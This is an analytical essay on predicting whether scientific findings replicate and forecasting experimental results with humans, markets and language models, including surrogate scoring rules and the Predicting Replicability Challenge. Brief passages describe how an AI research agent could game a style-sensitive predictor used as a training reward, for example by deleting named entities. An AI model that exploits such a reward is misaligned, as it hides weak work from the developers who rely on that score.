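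The replication rate also depends on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures of replication, and the share of papers that passed ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. Under one measure, a replication succeeds if the original effect lies within the replication's confidence interval. Under another, it succeeds if the effect is still significant when the old and new data are combined, which is easier to pass because it counts the original result again. The median correlation between pairs of measures was 0.51, so a predictor trained on one definition could often be wrong under another.

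Of 1,500 randomly selected papers, researchers began replications of 198 and completed 164. Which papers they replicated depended on cost, data and who was willing to do the work, so the tested papers were not a random sample of the 3,900. Psychology made up 24% of the original sample but 35% of the completed replications. Forecast accuracy on these papers may not carry over to studies that are too expensive or difficult to repeat.

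In August 2019, before the main rounds, Gordon and colleagues asked 226 participants to predict the replication rate across the whole programme. The average answer was 49%, almost exactly the rate that Tyner and colleagues later found for papers. The average forecast of the overall rate thus avoided the optimism of the earlier forecasts about single findings.

Participants predicted differences between fields less accurately. They expected economics to have the highest replication rate, at 58%, and psychology and education the lowest, at 42%. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) estimated 63% for education, the highest of any field, and 43% for economics, the lowest. The intervals are wide, and Tyner and colleagues found no significant differences between fields, so these estimates are weak evidence that the true order is reversed,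 but they don't support the forecasters' ranking. Participants also expected the rate to rise from 43% for the oldest papers to 55% for the newest, but Tyner and colleagues found no significant change by year.

### How different signs of credibility relate

Besides replication, SCORE tested reproducibility (getting the same result from the same data and analysis) and robustness (getting a similar result from the same data with other reasonable analyses). If findings that passed one of these tests usually passed the others, a developer could use an easy check, such as rerunning the code, in place of a replication, which takes much more work.

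Abatayo and colleagues found that reproducibility, robustness and replicability were hardly related, with pairwise correlations of 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23. The correlation between robustness and reproducibility is probably inaccurate, because the researchers chose claims for robustness tests partly based on whether they had already been reproduced. Other possible indicators of credibility had a median absolute correlation of only 0.08 with the three measures.

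Human and machine forecasts of replication had a median correlation of 0.23 with replication outcomes, ranging from −0.10 to 0.47. The correlation of 0.45 calculated earlier for an AUC of 0.76 is close to the top of that range. The median is lower partly because it includes the automated predictors, which did less well. Even so, the low median is a reason not to treat 0.76 as a settled estimate of how well people forecast.

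Because the measures are only weakly related, rewarding an agent for one of them would not necessarily improve the others. An agent that learned to produce perfectly reproducible papers might still not produce findings that hold up in new data, so a developer who wants both has to reward reproducibility and replicability separately.

### Paying for forecasts nobody will check

SCORE planned to test only about 5% of its claims, and Replication Markets offered participants more than $100,000 in total prizes (*You are invited to join Replication Markets*, 2019). The organisers therefore needed a fair way to judge forecasts about claims that might never be tested.

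The markets paid according to replication results, so traders had to wait a long time for payment. If traders cannot tell which claims will be tested, a 5% chance of a test reduces the expected profit from every trade but does not change the price at which a trade becomes profitable. The surveys could pay soon after each round because they compared each forecast with other people's answers and then corrected for the errors in those answers.

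The correction is necessary because rewarding agreement alone would encourage people to misreport. Suppose other forecasters say "yes" for 70% of the claims that would replicate and 20% of those that would not. Someone who believes a claim has a 60% chance of replicating should expect another forecaster to say "yes" with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50. If the payment depends on matching that answer, their best report is 50%, not the 60% they believe.

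Liu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, provide the correction. Let *Y* be the true outcome, 1 if the claim would replicate and 0 if it would not, and let *q* be the forecast. The method starts from a strictly proper scoring rule *S*(*q*, *Y*), which is one that gives the highest expected score to an honest forecast. The Brier score becomes such a rule if we subtract it from 1, so that higher is better:

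*S*(*q*, *Y*) = 1 − (*q* − *Y*)²

Since *Y* is unknown, the organiser picks another forecaster at random and turns that person's probability into a yes/no answer *Z*. A forecast of 0.7, for example, becomes a 1 with probability 0.7 and a 0 otherwise. This answer has two error rates. Let *a* be the chance that *Z* is 0 when *Y* is 1, and *b* the chance that *Z* is 1 when *Y* is 0. The surrogate score *R* is then

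*R*(*q*, 1) = [(1 − *b*) *S*(*q*, 1) − *a* *S*(*q*, 0)] / (1 − *a* − *b*) when *Z* = 1, and

*R*(*q*, 0) = [(1 − *a*) *S*(*q*, 0) − *b* *S*(*q*, 1)] / (1 − *a* − *b*) when *Z* = 0.

To see why this works, suppose the claim would replicate, so *Y* = 1. Then *Z* is 1 with probability 1 − *a* and 0 with probability *a*, and the expected score is

(1 − *a*) *R*(*q*, 1) + *a* *R*(*q*, 0).

When we substitute the two formulas, the terms with *S*(*q*, 0) cancel. What remains is

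[(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) − *ab*] *S*(*q*, 1) / (1 − *a* − *b*).

The bracket equals 1 − *a* − *b*, so the result is *S*(*q*, 1), the score the forecaster would have received if someone had run the replication. The same steps for *Y* = 0 give *S*(*q*, 0). An honest forecast therefore gets the highest score on average, as it would if it were scored against real outcomes.

As an example, take a forecast of 0.8 with the error rates from before, *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.2. The true score would be 0.96 if the claim replicated and 0.36 if it did not. The surrogate scores are

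*R*(0.8, 1) = (0.8 × 0.96 − 0.3 × 0.36) / 0.5 = 1.32

*R*(0.8, 0) = (0.7 × 0.36 − 0.2 × 0.96) / 0.5 = 0.12

The expected score matches the true score in both cases: 0.7 × 1.32 + 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.96 if the claim would replicate, and 0.2 × 1.32 + 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.36 if it would not.

The correction adds noise. If half the claims would replicate, the surrogate score for this forecast has about four times the variance of the true score, so an organiser would need about four times as many claims to measure a forecaster's skill equally well. The noise grows without limit as the other forecasters' answers get closer to guessing, because 1 − *a* − *b* approaches zero.

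### Finding the error rates without outcomes

The formula needs *a* and *b*, and the organiser cannot measure them directly without knowing which claims replicate. Liu and colleagues estimate them from how often forecasters agree. The organiser records how often one randomly chosen forecaster says "yes", how often two both say "yes" about the same claim, and how often three do. If *p* is the share of claims that would replicate, these three frequencies are

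*p*(1 − *a*)ᵏ + (1 − *p*)*b*ᵏ for *k* = 1, 2 and 3.

That gives three equations for the three unknowns *p*, *a* and *b*. For example, if *p* = 0.4, *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.2, the frequencies are 0.40, 0.22 and 0.142, and an organiser could calculate the error rates from those frequencies alone.

There is one complication, because a second solution fits equally well. In that solution, 60% of claims would replicate and the forecasters are usually wrong. The organiser therefore has to know whether more or less than half the claims would replicate. The full method rests on four assumptions:

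- The claims are similar in advance, so that a forecaster's error rates are the same for all of them.
- Once the true outcome is fixed, different people's information about a claim is independent.
- The share of claims that would replicate is not exactly half, and the organiser knows which side of half it is on.
- Each person uses the same strategy for every claim, such as always reporting honestly.

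SCORE came close to violating the third assumption. Tyner and colleagues found a replication rate of 49.3% when they counted papers and 55.1% when they counted claims, so it is unclear even from the final results whether the rate is above or below half. An organiser could instead assume that forecasters do better than chance, which also gives a single solution and is consistent with the evidence from earlier markets.

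The error rates are approximate because they are estimated from a limited number of claims and forecasters, but Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting inaccuracy in the scores shrinks as both numbers grow. They also tested the method on 14 sets of real human forecasts, and its scores reflected true accuracy better than those of other methods that do not use outcomes.

### The beauty-contest objection

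Critics compared the surveys to a Keynesian beauty contest. The economist John Maynard Keynes described a newspaper competition in which readers win by picking the faces that most other readers pick, so a clever entrant guesses what others will choose instead of judging beauty. If survey prizes depend on other people's answers, forecasters might likewise predict each other's answers instead of the result of the replication.

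The organisers of Replication Markets accepted that this could happen but thought it would be difficult. The survey scored participants against a corrected estimate based on independent answers, not against the later market price or the average answer. Distorting that estimate would take a lot of coordination, so honest forecasting was probably the best strategy. The mathematics supports this as long as the assumptions hold, because the correction removes the incentive to report 50% when a participant's real forecast is 60%.

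In the eighth round of surveys, the organisers discovered a coordinated attack that accounted for about a third of the responses. They concluded that it would have changed some forecasts and won some prizes, though fewer than they had feared.

The prizes also gave participants an incentive to misreport their beliefs. In the first survey, the top six participants received $80 each, the next six $40 and the next twelve $20. The proof shows that honesty gives the highest expected score, but a participant who wants to finish near the top may do better with extreme forecasts that occasionally score very well. Paying in proportion to the score would avoid this.

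Forecasters can also undermine the method without cooperating or trying to cheat. Suppose they all look only at the original p-value and predict replication whenever it is 0.005 or lower. Their answers always agree, so the three equations estimate error rates of zero. In the pooled data from the first four projects, their actual error rate would have been about 27%. A forecaster would then earn the most by giving a claim with a low p-value a 100% chance of replicating, although only 74% of such claims did.

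Real forecasters have more varied opinions, but they read the same papers and see the same p-values. The problem would be worse if a developer used this method to train an outcome predictor on the answers of several language models. The AI reviewers that Baumann and colleagues studied agreed with each other much more than with people, and the scoring rule would count their shared mistakes as correct.

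## Machine forecasts of replication

Human forecasts of replication are too slow to reward an agent during training, but an automated predictor could score a claim in seconds. SCORE paid three teams to build such predictors, and a public competition has since tested newer ones.

### SCORE's three systems

The Center for Open Science lists the three systems as Synthetic Markets (Pennsylvania State University), MACROSCORE (University of Southern California) and A+ (the company TwoSix Technologies). Synthetic Markets replaces human traders with bots. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) describes one version. A program reduces each paper to 41 features, including its statistics, its authors' records and its journal. Each bot represents one past paper and trades only on new papers with similar features. It buys "will replicate"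 contracts if its own paper replicated and "will not replicate" contracts if it failed to. During training, profitable bots produce slightly altered copies of themselves.

After each trade, a formula sets the new price. If traders have bought *a* contracts for success and *b* for failure, the price of a success contract is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *b*)/*L*))

where *L* controls how slowly the price moves. With *L* = 50, a lead of 30 success contracts gives a price of 0.65. The market is therefore a weighted vote among the most similar past papers.

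*Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) evaluated all three systems. The teams had designed them to predict human experts' assessments, probably because SCORE had human forecasts for thousands of claims but far fewer replication results. The systems' errors in predicting the experts' forecasts therefore add to the experts' own errors in predicting replication. Human forecasts with an AUC of 0.76 correlate with outcomes at about 0.45. If a system's scores correlate with those forecasts at 0.6 and contain no other information about the outcome, they correlate with outcomes at only 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27, equivalent to an AUC of 0.65.

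The systems did worse than that. Rajtmajer and colleagues found them modestly calibrated to the distribution of human judgements but unable to separate claims that replicated from claims that did not. Matching that distribution is a weak achievement, because someone who knew nothing about the claims could match it perfectly by assigning the human forecasts to them at random.

Brian Nosek told The New York Times (2026) that AI was "picking up some kind of signal" but would have to become much more accurate before anyone could use it on its own.

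### Earlier models that learned from text

Expectations were higher in 2020. Yang, Wu and Uzzi trained a model on papers with known replication results in *Estimating the deep replicability of scientific findings using human and artificial intelligence* (2020). In a talk that year, *The Replicability of Scientific Findings Using Human and Machine Intelligence*, Yang said that the team had trained the model on 96 studies and tested it on 317 others, and that it predicted replication better than statistics or individual reviewers. Kellogg Insight wrote in *How AI Can Help Weed Out Faulty Scientific Research* (2020) that artificial intelligence "could do the job better" than experts.

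The same researchers then trained a model on the main text of 388 papers and used it to score more than 14,000 psychology papers. In *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers* (Wu, Yang and Uzzi, 2023), they reported that experiments replicate less often than other studies and that media attention is correlated with replication failure. Both findings describe the model's scores, since nobody had repeated most of the studies.

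A group led by the psychologist Molly Crockett objected in a letter, *The limitations of machine learning models for predicting scientific replicability* (2023), and two of its members explained their case in the blog post *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability*. They argued that the 14,000 papers came from very different journals and subfields than the 388 training papers, and that such models can lose accuracy after even small changes in the data. Wu and colleagues had tested a model trained on one subfield on papers from another, but the critics replied that all the training papers had been prominent enough for someone to replicate. They also argued that authors could reword a paper to get a better score.

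Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023) rebuilt the model in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*. Among the 388 entries, they found 37 duplicates and three papers with conflicting labels. Their direct reconstruction reached an AUC of 0.68, compared with the original 0.74. After they removed the faulty entries and tuned the model, it reached 0.76, so the duplicates probably do not explain the original result.

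The researchers also found signs that the model had learned writing style. Of 220 linguistic features, 75 correlated significantly with its scores, when chance alone would produce about 11. Five remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. The strongest reported correlation was −0.45, for the number of named entities, such as people and places. The scores contained some relevant information, since they also correlated with p-values and sample sizes, which the researchers had removed from the text. But an agent can delete names from a paper much more easily than it can recruit more participants.

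*Reply to Crockett et al. and Mottelson and Kontogiorgos* (Wu et al., 2023) defends the scientific significance of machine learning for replication research. The critics wrote in a blog post that the reply did not engage with the substance of their objections. Other researchers have since tested predictors on new replications, which makes the disagreement easier to judge.

### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

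In 2025 the Center for Open Science opened a competition to predict whether research claims would replicate, with prizes of up to $15,000. Teams received about 300 results from past replication projects for training, then estimated the probability that each new claim would replicate, without knowing the result. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) reports on the first round, in which ten teams estimated probabilities for 132 SCORE claims. The teams received the text of each claim, details of the paper and, where available, the effect size and p-value. They could use any automated method, including language models.

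Every team had a better Brier score than the 0.33 expected from random numbers between 0 and 1, but none did better than the 0.25 from a constant forecast of 50%.

For the second round, the organisers released the first round's results as extra training data. Fifteen teams scored 130 more SCORE claims, and each team's best entry beat 0.25. The preprint *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that, across all entries, the median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66 and the median accuracy from 51% to 63%. Always predicting successful replication would have been 55% accurate in that round.

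The third round, which closed on 1 June 2026, used claims from a different programme, the Replicability Project: Health Behavior. Only eight of 15 teams beat 0.25.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with results | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Teams whose best entry beat 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Replication rate | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Uncertainty | 0.249 | 0.247 | 0.249 |
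| Gap between top and bottom fifths (percentage points) | 4 | 45 | 32 |

The last row compares replication rates for the fifth of claims with the highest forecasts and the fifth with the lowest. In round 2, for example, 78% of the top fifth and 33% of the bottom fifth replicated.

Each team could submit up to three sets of forecasts, and the organisers counted only the best-scoring one. In every round, this makes the teams look slightly more accurate than they were.

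### Why a useful forecast can score worse than 50/50

The Brier score has three parts. If a forecaster uses only a few different probabilities, we can group the claims by forecast, and

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error.

**Uncertainty** is *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of claims that replicated. It measures how hard the task is and is highest, at 0.25, when half the claims replicate. **Resolution** is the average squared difference between each group's replication rate and *s*, so it is higher when the forecasts better separate claims that replicate from claims that don't. **Calibration error** is the average squared difference between each group's forecast and its actual replication rate.

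Suppose a forecaster gives five claims a 90% chance of replicating and five others a 30% chance. Three of the first five replicate, and two of the second five do. Half the claims replicate overall, so uncertainty is 0.25. The groups' replication rates, 60% and 40%, are each 0.1 from the average, so resolution is 0.01. Calibration error is (0.3² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.05. The Brier score is 0.25 − 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time, although the forecaster gave higher chances to the group that replicated slightly more often. Forecasts of 60% and 40% would have scored 0.24.

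In round 1, the claims that the teams rated most likely to replicate did so hardly more often than those they rated least likely, and about half of the claims replicated regardless of the probability the teams gave. In round 2, the Center for Open Science found that resolution and calibration had both improved, though the forecasts were still too high for claims that failed to replicate.

The organisers want future models to score consistently below 0.20. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, resolution equals *r*² times uncertainty, where *r* is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, so

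Brier score = uncertainty × (1 − *r*²).

The human teams' median AUC of 0.76 corresponds to *r*² = 0.2, and 0.25 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.20. The target is therefore roughly what SCORE's human forecasters would have scored with perfect calibration. The round 2 median AUC of 0.66 would give about 0.23.

### A new field and a lower replication rate

Uncertainty was almost the same in all three rounds, so it cannot explain the weaker results in round 3. The Center for Open Science suggests that teams expected a replication rate like those in the earlier rounds, which was about ten percentage points too high. Resolution also fell, and the claims with the highest forecasts replicated much less often than predicted.

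The published figures allow a rough estimate of each effect. The top and bottom fifths alone contributed about 0.020 to resolution in round 2 and about 0.010 in round 3. If forecasts were otherwise well calibrated, raising all of them by 0.1 would add 0.1² = 0.01 to the calibration error. A typical team would therefore score 0.247 − 0.020 = 0.227 in round 2 and 0.249 − 0.010 + 0.010 = 0.249 in round 3. The round 3 score is just under the 0.25 threshold, and about half the teams fell on each side of it.

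With only 41 claims, luck can also affect the scores. A forecaster who always says 70% or 30% and is on the right side 65% of the time has an expected Brier score of 0.23, but has about a 24% chance of scoring above 0.25 on 41 claims and about a 10% chance on 130. All the teams scored the same claims, so an unlucky set would worsen many of their scores at once.

Even so, the results of the three rounds fit the critics' objection about changes in the data. The teams failed when they had only older replication projects to learn from, succeeded after receiving results from SCORE itself, and did less well in a new field. Seven new teams also joined in round 2, so the extra data may not explain all of the improvement.

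For training with GRPO, the loss of resolution matters more than the uniform error. SCORE's papers were all published by 2018, and an agent's papers may differ from them far more than health-behaviour studies do.

The reports on the three rounds compare the teams' scores but do not explain how the best entries worked, so they do not show whether the gains came from language models, better use of p-values or something else. The Center for Open Science requires teams to publish detailed descriptions of their methods at the end of the challenge, and promised a fuller analysis for the fall of 2026. Entries from before June 2026 could not use the stronger language models released since.

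### The original statistics as a baseline

A constant forecast of 50% is a weak baseline, because anyone with the original p-value can beat it on many sets of claims. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) calculates a study's predictive power, which is the chance that a replication will be significant given the original test statistic. The paper concludes that predictive power is a simple, cheap alternative to prediction markets.

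The simplest version of such a calculation assumes a replication of the same size and no other knowledge about the effect. If the original test statistic is *z*, the replication's statistic has mean *z* and variance 2, with one unit of variance from luck in each study. The chance of a significant result in the original direction is

Φ((*z* − 1.96)/√2).

An original p-value of 0.05 gives a 50% chance of replication, and one of 0.005 gives 73%. This version of the formula is too optimistic for published studies because of the winner's curse. It is still a useful baseline for machine predictors, because a system that does no better adds no predictive information beyond the p-value, even if it reads the whole paper.

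### Bots and people in one market

Chakravorti and colleagues tried to improve the bots' forecasts by adding human traders. In April 2023, 97 researchers traded alongside bots on 30 SCORE claims, five from each of six fields. The bots had been trained on 402 replication results, 252 of them in psychology. Each market ran for 12 hours. The researchers had $25 to invest in each claim, and each bot had $500.

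Of the 30 claims, 17 replicated. Based on the published prices, the bot-only markets had a Brier score of 0.249 and the hybrid markets 0.246. Giving every claim a 57% chance would also have scored 0.246. On the 15 claims that also had human-only markets, the humans scored 0.244, the hybrid markets 0.258 and the bots 0.262, so there is no sign that combining humans and bots beat humans alone.

Chakravorti and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion, that hybrid markets matched or outperformed the bots except in marketing and education. They measured accuracy by mean absolute error, which averaged 0.45 for the hybrid markets and 0.47 for the bots. But this measure rewards overconfidence. Forecasting that all 30 claims were certain to replicate would have produced an error of 0.43, lower than either average.

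A review on PREreview, a site for public comments on preprints, notes that the bots predicted success for every claim and that five claims per field are too few to rank the methods. The bots' prices were all between 0.61 and 0.76. Ranking the claims by these prices gave an AUC of 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the hybrid markets, but with only 30 claims, both figures are compatible with guessing.

### Simulated participants

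Another approach is to repeat the study with a language model in place of the participants. The model answers the questions from each experimental condition many times, and a standard statistical test is used to check whether the original effect appears. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) found that the simulated samples reproduced some of the effects that had replicated in people, but rarely those that had not. Small open models did about as well as GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model.

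The method depends on how much the simulated answers vary. Too little variation can make the test miss a difference between conditions or misjudge its size, but a setting that adds too much randomness makes many answers unusable. A model may also have read about a famous failed replication during training, which can inflate the results. Reviews of old papers can have the same problem.

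## Predicting experimental results before the experiment is run

Checking a replication forecast can take years, but many machine-learning experiments finish within hours or days. A developer can therefore test a predictor on an agent's own ideas and retrain it on the results. The question is also narrower than whether a paper will be cited or replicated, because the predictor only has to estimate whether a proposed change will improve a particular score.

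### Which of two ideas works better

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test in which a predictor reads two research ideas and predicts which will do better on a set of benchmarks. The ideas might be two ways of jailbreaking a chatbot (getting it to ignore its safety training). The correct answer is the idea that won on more benchmarks when researchers tried both.

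Wen and colleagues used language models to extract ideas and results from conference papers. They paired ideas whose results appeared in the same paper, so that differences between laboratories would not distort the comparison. They used 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Each test pair included at least one idea published after the training cutoff of their base model, GPT-4.1.

Their system searches for earlier papers on related methods and summarises them. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on the 6,000 pairs then makes the choice. As in the tests of Scientific Judge, a choice counts as correct only if it is right in both orders of the pair. The system scored 77%, while GPT-4.1 without the extra training scored 51.9% with the same search tool.

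The untrained models may have had some skill that their inconsistency hid, although Wen and colleagues describe them as no better than random guessing. Flipping a coin for each answer would score only 25% under this rule, and a model that answered consistently on 80% of pairs and was right on 65% of those would score 52%.

Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing judged 45 difficult pairs, with five voting on each. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the system on 29 (64.4%). Using only the best-performing researcher on each topic, chosen after seeing the results, gave 27 correct answers. The system's lead over the majority is encouraging, but with only 45 pairs, the 95% interval for its accuracy is roughly 50% to 78%.

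A predictor could do well on published papers by always choosing the newer idea, since authors usually report that their new method beats older ones. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that their system was about as accurate when the older idea had won as when the newer one had. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas also made little difference, though the system slightly favoured longer descriptions.

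The test most like an AI scientist agent's situation used 35 unpublished ideas, some generated by AI, that researchers had already carried out. The system's accuracy was 63.6%, well below its 77% on published ideas, but no published result could have helped it on these.

### How much a change will help

An agent often must choose among many small changes to the same experiment. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tested whether a language model could predict how much each change would improve the result. They collected 2,653 experiments from nine research environments, each with its own starting model, training recipe and measure of success. The experiments took 171,862 hours of H100 GPU time, an average of about 65 hours per experiment.

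The predictor, Claude Opus 5, read a description of the environment and the proposed change. In one condition it also read records of earlier experiments in the same environment, including their results. It had no special training for the task. The table compares its rankings of unseen changes with those from the better of two simple statistical methods that used the same records.

| Type of experiment | Records supplied | Rank correlation without records | Simple method with records | Claude with records |
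|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small language model from scratch | 320 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Training a diffusion language model | 536 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Teaching a small model mathematics | 180 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Reinforcement learning on code | 34 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Making a model run faster | 457 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

The average correlation rose from 0.506 without records to 0.774 with them. If we treat these as ordinary correlations in the best-of-*n* formula, picking the top forecast from 16 candidates would raise the true improvement by about 0.9 standard deviations without records and 1.4 with them. These figures avoid the problem with predictors that mainly recognise popular topics, because all the changes in an environment share a starting point and a goal.

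Wang and colleagues next used the forecasts to pick three changes out of 16. In the first environment in the table, random picks fell short of the best available improvement by an average of 0.0132 bits per byte, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts text. When Claude picked without records, the shortfall was 0.0028, and with records it was 0.0007. Claude's general knowledge alone therefore removed almost 80% of the shortfall from random picks.

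This helps explain why the benefit was smaller in a longer test. Over eight rounds, the predictor received 16 new candidates per round and chose three experiments each time. Compared with starting without any records, starting with 244 from the same environment raised the best improvement found by 15.8%, and starting with 244 from four other environments raised it by 11.6%. Both figures are averages over only five trials in one environment.

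The 244 records also cost far more to produce than the 24 experiments they helped to choose in each trial, so collecting them just for this purpose would make little sense. A laboratory that already saves its results, including the failures, could reuse them at almost no extra cost.

### Forecasting the exact score

A predictor can rank experiments well and still misjudge their results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested predictions of exact scores as part of a benchmark of how well models design experiments. Models or human experts proposed each experiment, and a separate coding agent carried it out. The predictor received the task, the proposed experiment, and the descriptions and scores of earlier experiments from the same run.

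The prediction test used 1,173 experiments from four tasks. Since scores vary more on some tasks than others, Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the average size of the change between consecutive scores earlier in the run. Suppose the earlier scores were 0.50, 0.56 and 0.54. They changed by 0.06 and 0.02, for an average of 0.04, so a forecast that misses the next score by 0.02 has a scaled error of 0.5. The benchmark caps each scaled error at 2 so that a few very large errors cannot dominate the average.

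Using the last score as the forecast gave an average error of 0.608, and using the best score so far gave 0.561. Even a perfect forecaster would make some errors, because the same training procedure can give different results with different random starting values. Jaffe and Sherburn ran 24 experiments nine times each and estimated this irreducible error at 0.211.

Models have closed half the gap between the weaker baseline's error of 0.608 and the estimated irreducible error of 0.211, which implies an error of about 0.41. Measured from the stronger baseline of 0.561, they have closed about 43% of the gap. But 0.211 is a low estimate because it leaves out differences in how the coding agent might implement the same description, so models may have closed more of the true gap.

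Errors have fallen by about 0.05 per year since GPT-4 Turbo. Jaffe and Sherburn extrapolate that models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030, with a 95% interval from October 2029 to December 2031. The date depends on their assumption that errors follow an S-shaped curve ending at the irreducible error, so the interval does not cover the possibility that progress stops before errors reach that level.

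Models are much better at running a research project than one would expect from these forecasts. In the main benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's score on each task with less than half the computing time, on average (a ratio of 2.3, 95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An agent that can run experiments does not need to predict each result accurately, because it can learn from the ones that surprise it. A training reward based only on forecasts would remove that chance to learn.

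### Experiments in biology and social science

In 2024, language models beat experts at BrainBench, a neuroscience forecasting test. Test-takers saw two versions of a study's abstract, one with altered results, and had to pick the real one. Models chose correctly 81% of the time and neuroscientists 63%, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes*. A model with additional training in neuroscience reached 86%. Choosing between two written results is easier than predicting a result from the method alone, so these scores probably overstate how well the models could have guided new experiments.

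*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, a later OpenAI test in which a model reads about a biology experiment without seeing the result and estimates the probability that the result will support a hypothesis. Seven academics provided 21 results that they had not shared publicly, so the model could not have memorised them. But with so few cases, a predictor with a true accuracy of 70% could easily score anywhere from 50% to 90%.

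In a 2026 study in *Nature*, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to forecast the results of 70 social science survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. The experiments had 119,330 participants and measured 469 effects. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate the participants and used the difference in average simulated answers between conditions as the forecast.

GPT-4's forecasts correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the work by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85. Correlations also remained high for studies that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended.

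They were lower in a second collection, made up of 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many treatments for the same goal. Pooled expert forecasts did about equally well on these megastudies. A developer choosing among an agent's ideas also has to compare similar treatments, so the megastudies may be the better guide to how well predictions would work for that choice.

GPT-4 also predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, according to a commentary from QUT, an Australian university. A researcher who took these forecasts at face value would plan experiments that were much too small. A study designed for an 80% chance of detecting the predicted effect would have only about a 29% chance of detecting an effect half that size. Combining GPT-4's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone.

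### Proposals without an experimental result

Forecasts are harder to evaluate when nobody has run the experiment. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other human experts. None of the other frontier models they tested did clearly better than guessing.

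To produce the labels, ten researchers rated proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their ratings. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher felt strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Before the discussions, and without selection for confidence, researchers had agreed with each other only 53% of the time. The 77% figure therefore applies to unusually clear cases.

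Some of the models' errors had little to do with research judgement. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question that had prompted them, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

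A low score on TASTE does not prove that a model would predict experiments badly, because the labels are opinions, and most experts in Wen and colleagues' comparison did no better than chance at predicting actual results. SoundnessBench (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a similar limitation because its main labels come from peer reviews. It uses 1,099 machine-learning proposals to test whether models can spot unsound methods before anyone spends computing time on them.

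*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) measured how much ratings of a research idea change once someone carries it out. Forty-three researchers each received a randomly assigned idea, written by either an expert or a language model, and spent more than 100 hours turning it into a short paper. Other experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The AI ideas had started with higher ratings but lost that lead, because their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality.

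*IdeaTaste* (2026) found evidence of a similar weakness. It gave six language models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with papers published in 2026. The models often chose the same tasks and general methods as human researchers but rarely the same concrete approach. In a blind review, experts rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers on presentation and furthest behind on expected success. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper received the lowest ratings, which makes it less likely that the models had found good directions that people had missed. A predictor that weights presentation heavily would overrate such proposals.

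### What makes a result forecastable

Records of similar experiments seem to matter most for prediction accuracy. Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models on the first environment in the table. Their rank correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them, so the weakest model with records did better than the strongest without. Letting Claude Opus 5 reason for as long as possible raised its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest reasoning setting raised it to 0.89.

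Wen and colleagues found that the type of record also matters. On 600 test pairs, GPT-4.1 scored 42.0% without looking anything up, 38.8% with the abstracts of related papers and 53.0% with summaries of the full papers. Abstracts made the model favour older ideas, perhaps because they leave out the detailed comparisons that show where a method fails. Training on past pairs helped much more, but training on the same data raised the older GPT-3.5 Turbo only from 45.0% to 53.7%. A predictor evidently also needs to know enough about current research to make use of past results.

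Records of other experiments help less when those experiments differ more from the one being predicted. When Wang and colleagues supplied records only from other environments, the average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73, but the average error in the predicted gains fell by just 7%. Such records can also mislead. One of the simple statistical methods predicted that a variant of Muon, a training algorithm, would improve a model called Nanochat by 0.018 bits per byte, because switching to Muon had helped in most environments. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse by 0.036. Claude avoided this mistake even without records, predicting that the variant would make Nanochat worse by 0.035. Predictions in the replication competition also depended on close examples.

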